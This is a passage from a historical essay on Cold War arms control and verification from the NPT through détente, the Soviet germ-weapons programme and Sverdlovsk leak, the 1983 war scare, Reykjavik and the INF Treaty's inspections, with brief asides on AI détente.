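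Under the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries without nuclear weapons promised never to acquire them and to let IAEA inspectors check their nuclear materials, which closed some of the gap that Atoms for Peace had left. In exchange they kept the right to peaceful nuclear technology. The five countries that had tested a bomb before 1967 promised not to help others get one and to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. The treaty required inspections only in countries without the bomb, so the United States and the Soviet Union, which had argued about inspections since 1946, could agree to it without accepting any themselves.

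The treaty has held up better than most people expected at the time, though India, Pakistan and Israel never signed it and France and China stayed out until 1992. It placed no immediate limits on the superpowers' own arsenals, which President Lyndon Johnson hoped to begin discussing at a summit in the Soviet Union that autumn. He called off the trip after Soviet tanks entered Czechoslovakia, seven weeks after the signing.

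## 1969 to 1979: the American–Soviet détente and its collapse

On 20 January 1969, the day Richard Nixon became president, the Soviet Union said it was ready for the missile talks that Johnson had called off after the invasion of Czechoslovakia. The talks opened that November. Within three years the two countries had accepted the first limits on their nuclear forces and signed agreements on trade, science and conduct at sea. Détente had collapsed by January 1980, when President Carter was organising a boycott of the Moscow Olympics.

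### Why both governments wanted it

The Soviet Union began a missile programme after the Cuban missile crisis, and by about 1970 it had more long-range missiles on land than the United States. Neither government could hope to strike first and escape retaliation. Building more missiles would cost a great deal and add little safety. Nixon also wanted to get out of Vietnam and hoped that Moscow would press North Vietnam to settle.

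Moscow was worried about China. Soviet and Chinese troops fought on their border in 1969, and Soviet officials began asking how other countries would react to a strike on China's nuclear installations. Kennedy's envoy had sounded out Khrushchev about such a strike six years earlier. A Soviet general quoted in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) remembered three General Staff exercises in the Far East for every one in the West. Nixon took advantage of the split by visiting Beijing in February 1972. Radchenko (2024) argues in *To Run the World* that the visit convinced the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, that he had to deal with Washington. Brezhnev received Nixon in Moscow that May even though the Americans were still bombing North Vietnam, a Soviet ally.

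Brezhnev wanted American grain, credit and technology, but in Radchenko's account he wanted recognition even more, and hoped the two countries would manage the world's affairs as equals. Some historians in Pomar, Stoner and colleagues' *Book Review Roundtable* on Radchenko's work think he overstates the role of prestige. Kathryn Stoner points to a planned economy that could no longer keep up with American technology. The two explanations are compatible, and either would have led Brezhnev to negotiate.

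### Missiles that satellites could count

Nixon and Brezhnev signed two agreements on 26 May 1972, known together as SALT I after the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty limited each country's missile defences to two sites, later reduced to one, with no more than 100 interceptors at each. Missile defences can create a security dilemma. A country with good defences might strike first and shoot down whatever its victim had left to fire, so its rival would build more missiles to get through. In 1967 the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, had found it hard to see why anyone would object to a purely defensive weapon. But by the second deadlock in the talks, the Soviet negotiators wanted a treaty on defences alone, while the Americans insisted that it cover offensive missiles too.

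The other agreement, an interim one meant to last five years, froze the number of launchers. Neither side could start new silos for long-range missiles after 1 July 1972. NTI's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks Treaty (SALT I)* gives the ceilings for missiles on submarines as 710 for the United States and 950 for the Soviet Union, which also had more missiles on land, roughly 1,600 to 1,054. Nixon accepted these numbers because the United States had more bombers, bases close to Soviet territory and better warheads. Congress was uneasy and asked that any future treaty not set lower limits for the United States than for the Soviet Union.

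Neither government let in the other's inspectors until the 1980s. Each relied on "national technical means", chiefly photographic satellites, and promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or hide what they were meant to count. Satellites were well suited to monitoring silos, which are large and take a long time to dig, and the big radars that a nationwide missile defence would need. Satellites would reveal cheating long before the cheater gained much, which gave its rival time to respond. A joint commission met privately to discuss suspicious activity. NTI notes that the interim agreement had no mechanism for dealing with a breach, so the remedy was to withdraw at six months' notice.

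The Heritage Foundation's *Examining SALT Violations and the Problems of Verification* listed new Soviet silos among its complaints, though Moscow said they were launch control centres. Its stronger point was about vague wording, which the Foundation thought the Soviet negotiators had left in place to make room for weapons they were about to test. The two sides had never agreed, for example, on what counted as a "heavy" missile. The Americans announced their own definition, the Soviet delegation declined to accept it, and the Soviet Union then deployed a missile well above the American limit without breaking any agreed rule. Any American who had expected Moscow to honour a definition it had refused to sign was being naive.

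The worst gap in SALT I, which both governments had left open, was that it counted launchers and not warheads. Since 1970 the United States had been fitting its missiles with several warheads that could each hit a different target. Suppose each side has 1,000 missiles in silos, and an attacker must aim two warheads at a silo to be confident of destroying it. With one warhead per missile, an attacker who fires everything destroys 500 silos and has nothing left to face the other 500. With three, 667 missiles can cover all 1,000 silos, which leaves the attacker 333 in reserve. Submarines would still have made such an attack suicidal, but each side could now imagine the other being tempted. Washington was ahead in this technology and had not wanted to bargain it away. The Soviet Union caught up by the middle of the decade, with larger missiles that could carry more warheads. Kissinger said in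 1974 that he wished he had thought through the consequences more carefully at the start.

The Incidents at Sea Agreement, signed the day before SALT I, was more modest. In the late 1960s American and Soviet ships had bumped each other and their aircraft had made mock attacks. The agreement told captains to keep a safe distance from ships they were watching, to use recognised signals, and not to simulate attacks or shine lights on the other side's bridges. According to the Federation of American Scientists, it set no limit on the size or weapons of either fleet. Satellites weren't needed to detect breaches, because the victim was always there to see them. Complaints went through the naval attachés in the two capitals, and officers from both navies met every year to go over them.

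### What each side thought it had signed

The summit ended on 29 May with a declaration of twelve principles, reprinted in the American Presidency Project's *Text of the "Basic Principles of Relations"*. Both countries promised restraint and agreed that efforts to obtain "unilateral advantage" at the other's expense were inconsistent with good relations. They also accepted "peaceful coexistence" as the basis of those relations. In Soviet doctrine, that phrase had long meant avoiding war between states while the struggle between capitalism and communism went on by other means. American Foreign Relations' *Superpower Diplomacy* says the Americans accepted a Soviet draft without significant changes, substituting "appearance for substance" in a way that was bound to disappoint.

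Soviet officials took the declaration seriously, but read it as a statement about status. Georgy Arbatov, who ran the Soviet institute for the study of the United States, wrote in February 1973 that the Americans had given up by contract their old belief in military superiority and "positions of strength" (Seventeen Moments in Soviet History, *Arbatov on Soviet-American Relations*). He took the declaration to mean that the United States would treat the Soviet Union as an equal. On this view, the Soviet Union could support its friends abroad, as Washington had always done.

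Many Americans thought the promise of restraint covered that. Nixon had been fairly careful, telling Congress on his return that he had not brought back instant peace. But he was running for re-election on hopes of a "generation of peace", and few voters would study what Soviet theorists meant by coexistence.

Brezhnev never hid how the Soviet Union interpreted détente. He said in December 1972 that the struggle between the two systems would continue in economics, politics and ideology, and that the aim was to keep it from leading to war. He told a party congress in 1976 that détente concerned relations between states and could not alter the laws of class struggle. He said Western leaders who professed surprise at this were showing "outright naivety" or, more probably, trying to confuse people.

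One of the two most visible achievements of détente came on 17 July 1975, when an American Apollo spacecraft docked with a Soviet Soyuz and the crews shook hands in orbit. Engineers from both countries had spent three years designing a docking system together and visiting each other's space centres, which was more openness than either military would have allowed. But neither side was risking much, so the flight revealed little about how either would behave when something important was at stake. American and Russian spacecraft did not dock again until 1995.

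Two weeks after the handshake, thirty-five countries signed the Helsinki Final Act. Brezhnev got what he had wanted for years, a Western promise to treat Europe's post-war borders as inviolable. In return he accepted advance notice of large military exercises, and human rights clauses that Mark Pomar, in the roundtable on Radchenko's book, calls a "poison pill". Citizens' groups in Moscow and Prague began publicly reporting breaches of the Final Act, and their governments jailed many members. Pomar thinks human rights were one of the main reasons détente failed, while Radchenko gives them much less weight. The human rights clauses did make détente harder to defend in the West, because every arrest gave opponents another argument against it.

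### How it came apart

The first serious test of the 1972 promises came in the Middle East. At their June 1973 summit, Nixon and Brezhnev signed an agreement to consult urgently whenever there was a risk of nuclear war, and Brezhnev warned Nixon that the Arab states might go to war. On 6 October Egypt and Syria attacked Israel. Soviet leaders had learned of the plan a few days earlier and had begun flying Soviet families home, without telling Washington. Both powers then sent arms to their clients.

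During the 1973 Arab–Israeli war, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on a ceasefire, but Israel kept fighting and surrounded an Egyptian army. Brezhnev wrote to Nixon that if the two countries could not act together, he might have to consider "taking appropriate steps unilaterally". The United States put its forces worldwide, including nuclear forces, on higher alert. The Kennan Institute gives aides on both sides much of the credit for easing the crisis. Yuri Andropov, the head of the KGB, suggested to Brezhnev that the Americans and Egyptians were trying to wear him out, and Kissinger pressed Israel to stop. Brezhnev didn't answer the alert with one of his own, and the crisis passed in a few days.

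Kissinger then spent two years using diplomacy to draw the Soviet Union's most important Arab partner, Egypt, out of its camp. Earlier in 1973, on a boar hunt outside Moscow, Brezhnev had talked to him about running the world together. If the 1972 declaration forbade unilateral advantage, the United States had gained a great deal by ignoring it.

Congress did more damage to détente in the winter of 1974–75. Senator Henry Jackson and Representative Charles Vanik had amended the trade bill Brezhnev was counting on, so that the Soviet Union would get normal tariffs only if it let its citizens emigrate freely. Kissinger preferred to settle the matter quietly, and had told senators in September 1974 that a deal was close. The bill became law on 3 January 1975, and Moscow rejected the trade agreement within two weeks. Jewish emigration fell from about 35,000 in 1973 to about 13,000 in 1975. The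 fall began before the law passed, and the number rose to about 51,000 in 1979, when Moscow wanted the Senate to approve another arms treaty. The Soviet government did respond to incentives, but it would not be seen to obey an American law. The quarrel also left Brezhnev with much less to show his colleagues in return for restraint.

Portugal gave up its colony of Angola in November 1975, while three local movements fought to succeed it. The United States secretly funded two of them, South Africa invaded to help them, and the Soviet Union armed the third, which won with the help of thousands of Cuban soldiers. Fidel Castro appears to have sent the soldiers largely on his own initiative, but they came to depend on Soviet transport. Americans saw them as a Soviet proxy army, but Congress, wary after Vietnam, cut off funding for the movements the United States backed. In March 1976 President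 Gerald Ford, facing a challenge from Ronald Reagan for the Republican nomination, stopped using the word détente.

The Soviet Union sent arms and Cuba sent troops to Ethiopia in 1977. The Soviets were also replacing their old missiles aimed at western Europe with mobile ones that carried three warheads each and that no agreement covered. President Jimmy Carter still signed a second treaty, SALT II, in June 1979. It set equal limits on both sides and restricted missiles with multiple warheads. But the treaty was in trouble in the Senate well before the Soviet army invaded Afghanistan in the last week of December. Soviet leaders feared that the communist government in Kabul would collapse or turn to the Americans. They had less reason to hold back than in 1972, since they had no trade agreement, SALT II was stalled, and NATO had just decided to put new missiles in Europe. Carter asked the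 Senate to set the treaty aside, restricted grain sales and called for a boycott of the Moscow Olympics.

### A treaty with no checks

Soviet conduct in Africa was at least visible. The most serious breach of faith in the 1970s was secret, and it concerned germ weapons.

In November 1969 Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons, which his advisers thought added little to a country with a nuclear arsenal. Britain had already proposed a treaty to ban them, but the Soviet Union opposed the idea until 1971. Washington and Moscow then settled the final text between them, removing the British provisions on verification and research. The Biological Weapons Convention, signed on 10 April 1972, forbade its members to develop, produce or stockpile such weapons. A country that suspected a breach could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

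By then Soviet leaders had probably already decided to expand their own programme. Zilinskas dates the decision to between 1969 and 1971. It was an odd choice, because the existing programme was doing badly and some generals wanted to close it, since they had nuclear weapons. He credits two men with saving it. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a gifted biochemist with access to Brezhnev, wanted money for genetics, which Stalin's favourite agronomist, Trofim Lysenko, had wrecked. Ovchinnikov is supposed to have said that nobody would fund ten medicines, but one weapon would get full support. His ally was Yefim Smirnov, the general in charge of germ warfare. They could argue that the Americans were secretly doing the same work in universities and private companies. Zilinskas relies heavily on interviews with scientists who never saw the top-level papers, which are still secret, so the motives are partly his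 reconstruction.

Nixon's announcement ought to have been a convincing signal. The Army destroyed its stocks in front of journalists, and in August 1972 Soviet officials toured its former laboratories. The head of the delegation complained that the visit was superficial, and KGB officers kept telling Soviet scientists that the American programme continued. The Americans had also undermined their own signal by running a deception operation until mid-1971 to make Moscow think they still had a secret programme, although the available Soviet records of the decision show no sign of it. The larger problem was that the people who interpreted American behaviour for the Soviet leadership needed an American threat to justify their budgets.

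The new programme's civilian arm, Biopreparat, posed as a pharmaceutical organisation. Issues in Science and Technology's *Bioweapons from Russia* counts five military facilities and nearly fifty institutes and factories under civilian cover. Their scientists tried to make plague and anthrax resistant to antibiotics, and to combine viruses. They also made weapons from smallpox and the Marburg virus, which has killed more than 80 percent of the people infected in some outbreaks. Of about 4,200 employees at one virus institute, some thirty were cleared to be told officially that the work was offensive. Zilinskas's interviewees thought the weapons were for use against the survivors of a nuclear war, or against China.

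### The leak at Sverdlovsk

In April 1979 people in the southern part of Sverdlovsk, a closed industrial city in the Urals, began to die of anthrax. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. That October, emigrés in West Germany reported an accident at a germ-weapons plant. American analysts rechecked their satellite pictures from the spring and found roadblocks and decontamination trucks around a military site called Compound 19.

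The CIA asked Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had long campaigned against biological weapons, to look at the evidence. As Wampler and Blanton (2001) recount in *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak*, he was sceptical. In 1988 Soviet doctors brought autopsy material to the United States, and Meselson called their account "completely plausible". He kept asking to investigate in person, and in 1992 the new Russian government let him.

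By then the KGB had confiscated the hospital records. Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues (1994), in *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979*, worked from a list of 68 dead, gravestones, doctors' private notes and interviews with families. They mapped where each victim had probably been during the day in the first week of April. Of the 66 they could place, 60 had been in a strip running about four kilometres south from Compound 19. Five of those 60 normally lived and worked elsewhere but had attended reserve classes at an army base inside the strip, starting on Monday 2 April. Sheep and cattle had died in six villages further along the same line, up to 50 kilometres away. Weather records showed that the wind blew that way on 2 April and almost never for the rest of the month. Anthrax spores must have escaped from the compound that day. Former insiders later said that maintenance staff had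 failed to replace a filter.

Meselson's team could not tell how much anthrax had escaped, and thought it might have been less than a gram, an amount small enough to be consistent with defensive research. American weapons experts laughed at that estimate, and the evidence about the plant's purpose has supported them. After the accident the Soviet government moved production to Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan, where a new plant could make an estimated 300 tons of anthrax in 220 days.

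Defectors exposed the scale of the programme. Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute, fled to Britain in 1989 and described an effort ten times larger than Western intelligence had estimated, according to the Federation of American Scientists. When London and Washington complained privately in May 1990, Biopreparat officials drafted a denial. Its deputy director, Ken Alibek, carried the denial to a deputy foreign minister, who told Alibek he knew none of it was true. Alibek defected in 1992. President Boris Yeltsin, who had been the party boss in Sverdlovsk when the anthrax escaped, admitted the violation that year, but the Russian government has since resumed denying it.

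American accusations in these years were not always right. In the early 1980s the Reagan administration also accused Soviet allies of spraying a fungal poison, "yellow rain", on people in south-east Asia, but investigators never substantiated the charge. Meselson had worked on that case, which helps explain why he distrusted the same agencies about Sverdlovsk. Without a right to visit, outsiders could not tell that the Sverdlovsk charge was true and the yellow rain charge was false.

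Joining the treaty was not in itself naive, because the United States had already decided to give up the weapons and could still answer an attack with nuclear weapons. Leaving out inspections was a more serious mistake. Inspectors probably wouldn't have stopped the programme, since a plant that makes vaccines looks much like one that makes anthrax. But one visit to Sverdlovsk in 1979 might have settled a question that instead took thirteen years to answer.

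### Was détente naive?

Reagan called détente a "one-way street" that the Soviet Union had used to pursue its own aims. A remark attributed to Brezhnev supports this view. In 1971 he reportedly told the Politburo that communists had to "string along with the capitalists for a while" to get their credit and technology, and that by the mid-1980s the Soviet Union could return to a more aggressive policy. The quotation is second-hand, and Brezhnev had reason to sound tough because he was answering colleagues who opposed détente. Zilinskas reports that Brezhnev physically trembled in military exercises when he had to decide whether to use nuclear weapons. He may have meant to outlast the West and also been terrified of fighting it.

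Some American conservatives defend détente on much the same terms. Goldman (2022), in *Two Kinds of Détente*, thinks that Kissinger's arms control failed miserably, but that it gave American engineers time to put digital electronics into weapons. In 1982 Israel used these weapons to destroy nearly a hundred Soviet-built aircraft over Lebanon and lost only one of its own. If Goldman is right, both governments were using the pause to prepare for renewed competition, and the Americans prepared better.

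The historian Niall Ferguson, who has since called for an AI détente, wrote in 2022 that détente "kept the first Cold War cold". That is hard to prove, because nuclear weapons kept the peace without détente before 1969 and again in the early 1980s, when relations were terrible. The evidence from October 1973 supports a weaker claim. Détente did not prevent a confrontation, but the two governments had become used to talking to each other, and both looked for a way out once it began.

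The charge of naivety fits some parts of détente much better than others. Nixon and Kissinger did not have to trust Brezhnev about missile silos, because they could count them. They could not verify the 1972 promise of restraint in the same way, and the two sides understood it differently. The White House then let the public believe that the rivalry was ending, so Soviet intervention in Angola looked like a betrayal, although it was roughly what Brezhnev had said he would do. A more candid president might have kept more public support for détente, though probably not after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan.

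Several of the narrower agreements outlasted détente. Both sides kept to the SALT I limits after they expired in 1977, and formally observed the main limits of SALT II until 1986, although the Senate never approved it. In April 1980, four months after the invasion of Afghanistan, the US Navy accused Soviet ships and aircraft of harassing one of its vessels in the Barents Sea and considered postponing the annual review of the Incidents at Sea Agreement. According to Winkler (2022) in *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations*, a Pentagon lawyer pointed out that the review was the place to complain about such incidents. The Americans went to Moscow in May, raised the incidents, and refused the lavish dinners. Their hosts were hurt by the refusal and repeatedly pointed out that the Soviet Navy had not invaded Afghanistan.

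## 1980 to 1991: Reagan, Gorbachev and inspections on the ground

In 1981 the KGB began an operation called RYaN, from the Russian words for "nuclear missile attack". KGB officers abroad looked for signs that the West was about to strike first. Yuri Andropov started RYaN as head of the KGB and became Soviet leader in November 1982. His generation remembered June 1941, when the German army invaded after Stalin had explained away repeated warnings. A study published by the CIA (1997) suggests that Stalin's heirs overcorrected for Stalin's preference for comforting interpretations of intelligence by having officers look for evidence of the worst case. Officers had to send in alarming reports even when they didn't believe them.

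### What Reagan learned from 1983

On 8 March 1983 President Ronald Reagan called the Soviet Union an "evil empire", and fifteen days later he announced the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a research programme for a shield against missiles, partly based in space. Reagan thought the shield was plainly humane. The Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov, accused him of preparing a first strike, since a shield could protect the United States from retaliation. The same reasoning had led both countries to limit missile defences in 1972.

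On 1 September 1983 a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner that had strayed into Soviet airspace, killing all 269 people aboard. Reagan's government called it deliberate murder, although by the next day American intelligence analysts had concluded that the Soviets probably didn't know the plane was civilian. The Soviet military ordered the pilot to lie about having tried to warn the airliner. In private, Soviet officials told the Politburo that American intelligence had staged the incident. Andropov announced that anyone who still had illusions about Reagan's government had now lost them completely.

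In November 1983 the NATO allies held Able Archer, an annual exercise in which commanders practised releasing nuclear weapons. *The 1983 War Scare Declassified and For Real* (Jones, Blanton and Harper, 2015) published a secret review of the Soviet response, which the American president's intelligence advisory board had written in 1990 with access to all the American files. Soviet forces grounded nearly all their aircraft for a week, apparently to have them ready for combat, and moved nuclear weapons out of storage by helicopter. Leonard Perroots, an American air force intelligence general, saw signs of the alert and chose not to match it. The board concluded that the exercise might have put relations on a "hair trigger".

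The historian Simon Miles disagrees in *The War Scare That Wasn't*, which uses archives from across the Soviet bloc. Warsaw Pact observers knew that Able Archer was an exercise, and they ended their alert on 9 November, the day its script reached nuclear weapons. The Politburo met six days later and discussed domestic business. In September, a new Soviet satellite system had falsely reported a mass launch of American missiles, but the duty officer dismissed the report and the General Staff immediately accepted his judgement. Miles also traces most accounts of a near-disaster to one man, Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer who was spying for Britain. Miles has better evidence about the Soviet leaders than the American board, which could only infer what they thought from what Soviet forces did. But he doesn't think the leaders were relaxed. In June 1983 Andropov told Averell Harriman, once Kennedy's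 envoy, that war could come through miscalculation, which he called the two countries' "common foe".

Reagan had trouble believing that anyone could fear the United States. A week after the exercise he wrote in his diary that the Soviets were so "paranoid about being attacked" that somebody should tell them, without being soft on them, that nobody intended to attack. In May 1984 the CIA's analysts advised him that Soviet leaders did not expect a war. He was still unsure that June, when he wrote that he had good reason to think the Soviets were plotting against his country, but "maybe they are scared of us & think we are a threat" (diary entry reprinted in National Security Archive, 2013). He wanted to meet their leader to find out whether they were afraid.

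That is a fair summary of the security dilemma, and Reagan reached it without deciding that the Soviet Union was harmless. According to the CIA study, the coming election probably did more to soften his public tone in early 1984. That is plausible, but he was not writing his diary for voters. The lesson does not depend on how dangerous Able Archer was. The advisory board thought American analysts had made a grave error by assuming that the Kremlin must know, as they did, that the United States would not start a war.

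### The alien remark

Reagan got his meeting with Mikhail Gorbachev, who had become Soviet leader that March, in Geneva on 19 and 20 November 1985. Over dinner at the Soviet mission on the first evening, Reagan told the foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, that news of hostile aliens approaching on Halley's Comet, which was then on its way past the Earth, would unite all the peoples of the world. Writers on AI still borrow the remark. He repeated the idea in his toast, which an interpreter recorded in the US State Department's *Geneva (Reagan-Gorbachev) Summit (impromptu dinner toasts)* (1985).

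Reagan also raised the idea with Gorbachev in private. Two weeks later he told pupils at a high school in Fallston, Maryland, that he had asked Gorbachev to think how easy their task would be if another species threatened the planet (Reagan Library, 1985). The Christian Science Monitor's *Reagan and Gorbachev agreed to fight UFOs* (2009) noted that Gorbachev confirmed the story on American television that year. In the version quoted by the website We Are The Mighty, Reagan asked whether the Soviet Union would help if someone from outer space attacked the United States, and Gorbachev replied, "No doubt about it." In a speech in Moscow in February 1987, Gorbachev said he wouldn't dispute the idea but thought it was early to worry about such an invasion.

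Reagan's best-known remark about an alien threat comes from his speech to the United Nations General Assembly on 21 September 1987. He said he occasionally thought "how quickly our differences worldwide would vanish" if the world faced one. He then asked whether an alien force was already among us, by which he meant war and the threat of war, but people who quote him usually leave that out. In a short LessWrong post, *Will international AI alignment cooperation trump the rights of weaker countries?*, Brit asks whether an AI with the wrong goals would be Reagan's alien threat. Brit worries that great powers that needed each other that badly might settle their quarrels at the expense of places like Taiwan.

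The remark expressed a wish, and Reagan's own conduct did not match it. In the same speech, he demanded that the Soviet army leave Afghanistan and defended SDI (Reagan Library, 1987). Invaders from space would threaten both countries and benefit neither. Nuclear weapons also threatened everybody, but each government relied on them for its safety, so their existence had not made the two countries' differences vanish.

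### Reykjavik

Gorbachev proposed a quick meeting in Iceland, which Reagan's advisers expected to be preparation for a later summit. When the two men met in Reykjavik on 11 October 1986, Gorbachev offered a series of large concessions. By the second afternoon they were discussing abolishing all ballistic missiles within ten years and then, briefly, all nuclear weapons.

Gorbachev's one condition was that both countries promise not to leave the 1972 treaty on missile defences for ten years, and keep any testing of space-based defences inside laboratories. Reagan accepted the ten years, but his final offer, recorded in the National Security Archive's *Transcript of Gorbachev-Reagan Reykjavik Talks, Final Meeting* (1986), kept the right to do all the research, development and testing that the treaty permitted. They disagreed about how much testing the treaty permitted, and the talks ended there.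 As they parted, Gorbachev said he didn't know what more he could have done, and Reagan replied, "You could have said 'yes,'" according to Klein's account on the History Channel's website.

Reagan had tried to remove the difficulty by promising to share the shield once it worked. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Reagan's Parting Shot*, Gorbachev told him, "I don't believe you're going to share it," and said the Americans wouldn't even sell his country oil-drilling technology. Reagan seems to have been sincere, and Gorbachev's refusal baffled him. He wrote in his memoirs, as quoted in The New York Review of Books, that he had always felt American deeds must make it clear to anyone that Americans were a moral people. Dean Acheson had made the same assumption about NATO in 1949.

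But Gorbachev had reason to refuse even if he believed Reagan. The United States would have had to hand over the missile shield after building it, when it no longer needed anything in return, and Reagan would have left office long before. This is a very clear example of the commitment problem. Inspections can show whether a rival is building something now, but not whether its next president will share it.

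Both men may have been worried about unlikely outcomes. Jack Matlock, Reagan's adviser on the Soviet Union, later argued that the laboratory limit would hardly have affected research at such an early stage. The Soviet physicist Andrei Sakharov, whom Gorbachev had just released from internal exile, called SDI a "Maginot line in space" that an attacker could defeat cheaply. He urged Gorbachev to stop making every other agreement depend on limiting it. At the end of February 1987 Gorbachev agreed to negotiate separately on intermediate-range missiles.

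### The INF Treaty

The Soviet SS-20 missiles aimed at western Europe, and the American missiles that NATO deployed in reply, had helped to end the détente of the 1970s. In 1981 Reagan had offered to cancel the American missiles if the Soviet Union scrapped all of its own. Many people thought he made the offer because he expected Moscow to refuse it. Gorbachev accepted it, and on 8 December 1987 he and Reagan signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty in Washington.

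The INF Treaty banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, nuclear or conventional. Each country had 18 months to destroy those with ranges up to 1,000 kilometres and three years to destroy the rest. Atomic Archive's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty* gives the totals as 846 American missiles and 1,846 Soviet ones. Crews blew them up, burned them or sawed them in half. The treaty removed only about 4 percent of the two countries' warheads and let each side keep the nuclear material from them. It did not cover missiles on ships or aircraft.

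Its inspections were new. Soviet governments had treated inspectors as spies since 1946, but Gorbachev had accepted inspections of military exercises in Europe in 1986. That summer he also let a private group of American scientists set up earthquake monitors near his main nuclear test site. For the INF Treaty the two governments first exchanged lists of every missile, launcher and base. Then inspectors checked them in stages:

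- Between 30 and 90 days after the treaty took effect on 1 June 1988, each side visited the other's sites and counted what was there.
- Inspectors watched as the other side's crews destroyed the missiles.
- When a base closed, they came back to confirm that it had stopped work.
- Each country could also demand up to 20 visits a year at short notice to sites on the list, for the first three years. The number then fell, and the right lasted thirteen years in all.
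- Each could keep a permanent team outside one of the other's missile factories, the Americans at Votkinsk in the Urals and the Soviets at Magna in Utah.

The Americans insisted on monitoring the Votkinsk factory because it was still making a permitted long-range missile, the SS-25, which looked very like the banned SS-20. According to the National Academies' *A Status Report on INF Inspections*, they wanted to be sure that only SS-25s left the factory. At the time of the Federation of American Scientists' count, American inspectors had made 452 visits, in addition to monitoring Votkinsk.

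Banning the whole class of missiles made inspection easier. If each side had kept a hundred, as the negotiators at one point intended, an inspector who found a missile would have had to prove that it exceeded the limit. Under a total ban, any missile found after the deadline was a violation.

The Americans came to have doubts about inspections too. For forty years it had been convenient to ask for inspections that Moscow was sure to refuse. But when the Soviet side agreed in 1987 to an American proposal for visits to almost any suspicious site, American intelligence agencies and arms companies objected to having Soviet inspectors in their own buildings. Washington then narrowed its proposal to the listed sites. Even so, Reagan quoted the Russian proverb "trust, but verify" so often that Gorbachev teased him about it at the signing.

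### The radar at Krasnoyarsk

The older treaty on missile defences allowed each country to build new early-warning radars only on the edge of its territory, facing outwards, because a big radar in the interior could also guide a defence of the whole country. In the summer of 1983 American satellites photographed a huge radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, hundreds of kilometres from the nearest border and facing across thousands of kilometres of Soviet land.

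Moscow said the radar was for tracking satellites, which the treaty permitted. Its shape and direction made that hard to believe, and Reagan's government declared it a violation. In September 1987 Soviet officials let three American congressmen walk around the unfinished building. They thought it was badly built and poorly suited to directing a missile defence, but its location still broke the treaty. Construction stopped the next month. For two more years Moscow offered to dismantle the radar only if the United States accepted limits in return, and complained about new American radars in Greenland and Britain. In September 1989 Shevardnadze dropped the conditions. The next month he told the Soviet parliament that the station, as large as an Egyptian pyramid, had openly violated the treaty.

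The Soviet military had apparently wanted to close a gap in its warning of missile attack, and chose the site because building on the frozen northern coast would have cost far more. The radar was a real breach, though probably less sinister than it looked. As with missile silos, satellites exposed the cheating before anyone had gained from it. They did not do the same for the germ-weapons programme, which was then running at full scale. Detection alone did not correct the radar breach. That took six years, an American refusal to finish a treaty on long-range missiles while the radar stood, and a Soviet government willing to admit the breach.

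### Troop cuts as evidence

The political scientist Andrew Kydd uses Gorbachev's policy as the main historical case for his theory of reassurance. He argues that Gorbachev's early gestures failed because they gave up little. In August 1985 Gorbachev stopped nuclear tests and invited the United States to do the same, but the Soviet Union had just finished a series of tests and could resume at any time. Western governments began to change their minds when he did things that a state planning to dominate Europe would not have done. He accepted the INF Treaty, which required the Soviet Union to destroy more missiles than the United States, and he withdrew Soviet troops from Afghanistan by February 1989.

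On 7 December 1988 Gorbachev told the United Nations that he would cut the Soviet armed forces by 500,000 soldiers and 10,000 tanks, without asking for anything in exchange. Six tank divisions would leave East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Hungary, along with units that specialised in crossing rivers under fire. The Soviet Union would badly need those units to attack West Germany but could spare them if it meant only to defend itself, so withdrawing them was a much smaller sacrifice if its intentions were defensive.

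George H. W. Bush, who became president in January 1989, was not yet persuaded and spent months reviewing policy. His defence secretary, Dick Cheney, guessed publicly that Gorbachev would fail and be replaced by somebody more hostile. Cheney's worry was reasonable, because a costly signal from one government is weak evidence about the next. For Kydd, the decisive evidence came that autumn, when communist governments fell across eastern Europe and the Soviet troops there stayed in their barracks.

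The Soviet Union was running out of money and had to cut something, but its choice of cuts was still evidence of good intentions. A hostile government that needed to save could have started with forces that mattered less to an invasion. The Chinese government had also shown in Tiananmen Square that June that a communist party could still choose to shoot. A stronger reason for caution is that the West could infer nothing about Soviet germ weapons from Gorbachev's good faith in Europe.

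After a failed coup in Moscow in August 1991, officials in Washington began to fear that short-range Soviet nuclear weapons might go missing as the country broke up. On 27 September Bush announced that he would withdraw nearly all such American weapons from overseas bases and ships, and invited Moscow to do the same. Gorbachev replied with similar measures eight days later. The exchange worked quickly, without a treaty or verification, because neither side much wanted the weapons and both feared losing control of them.

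### What ended the Cold War

The nuclear danger can't fully explain why the rivalry eased, though some people credit it. The danger had been just as great in 1962 and 1975, and the rivalry went on, so something else must have changed. The danger did frighten the leaders, who declared together in Geneva that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". The explosion at Chernobyl in April 1986 then showed Gorbachev what a small fraction of such a war would be like. Nuclear weapons may also have made it safe for him to retreat, since nobody was going to invade a country that had thousands of them. On this account the technology made restraint safer but didn't make the leaders want it, and that safety depended on both sides keeping a deterrent that the other couldn't destroy.

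One explanation for the Soviet retreat is economic. Growth had almost stopped, the military took perhaps 15 to 20 percent of national output, and the price of oil collapsed in 1986. Days after the SDI speech, Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov, the chief of the Soviet General Staff, privately told an American journalist that his country could not match the quality of American weapons for a generation or two. Modern weapons depended on computers, he said, and American children played with them while his own ministry didn't have one in every office. The political scientists Stephen Brooks and William Wohlforth have argued that this kind of decline explains most of the retreat. If they are right, technology helped end the rivalry mainly because one side was losing the technological competition, which is a much less comforting precedent for two countries that are nearly equal. The economic explanation is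 also incomplete, because Andropov knew about the decline and responded with RYaN, and in Fearon's model a declining state may attack while it still can.

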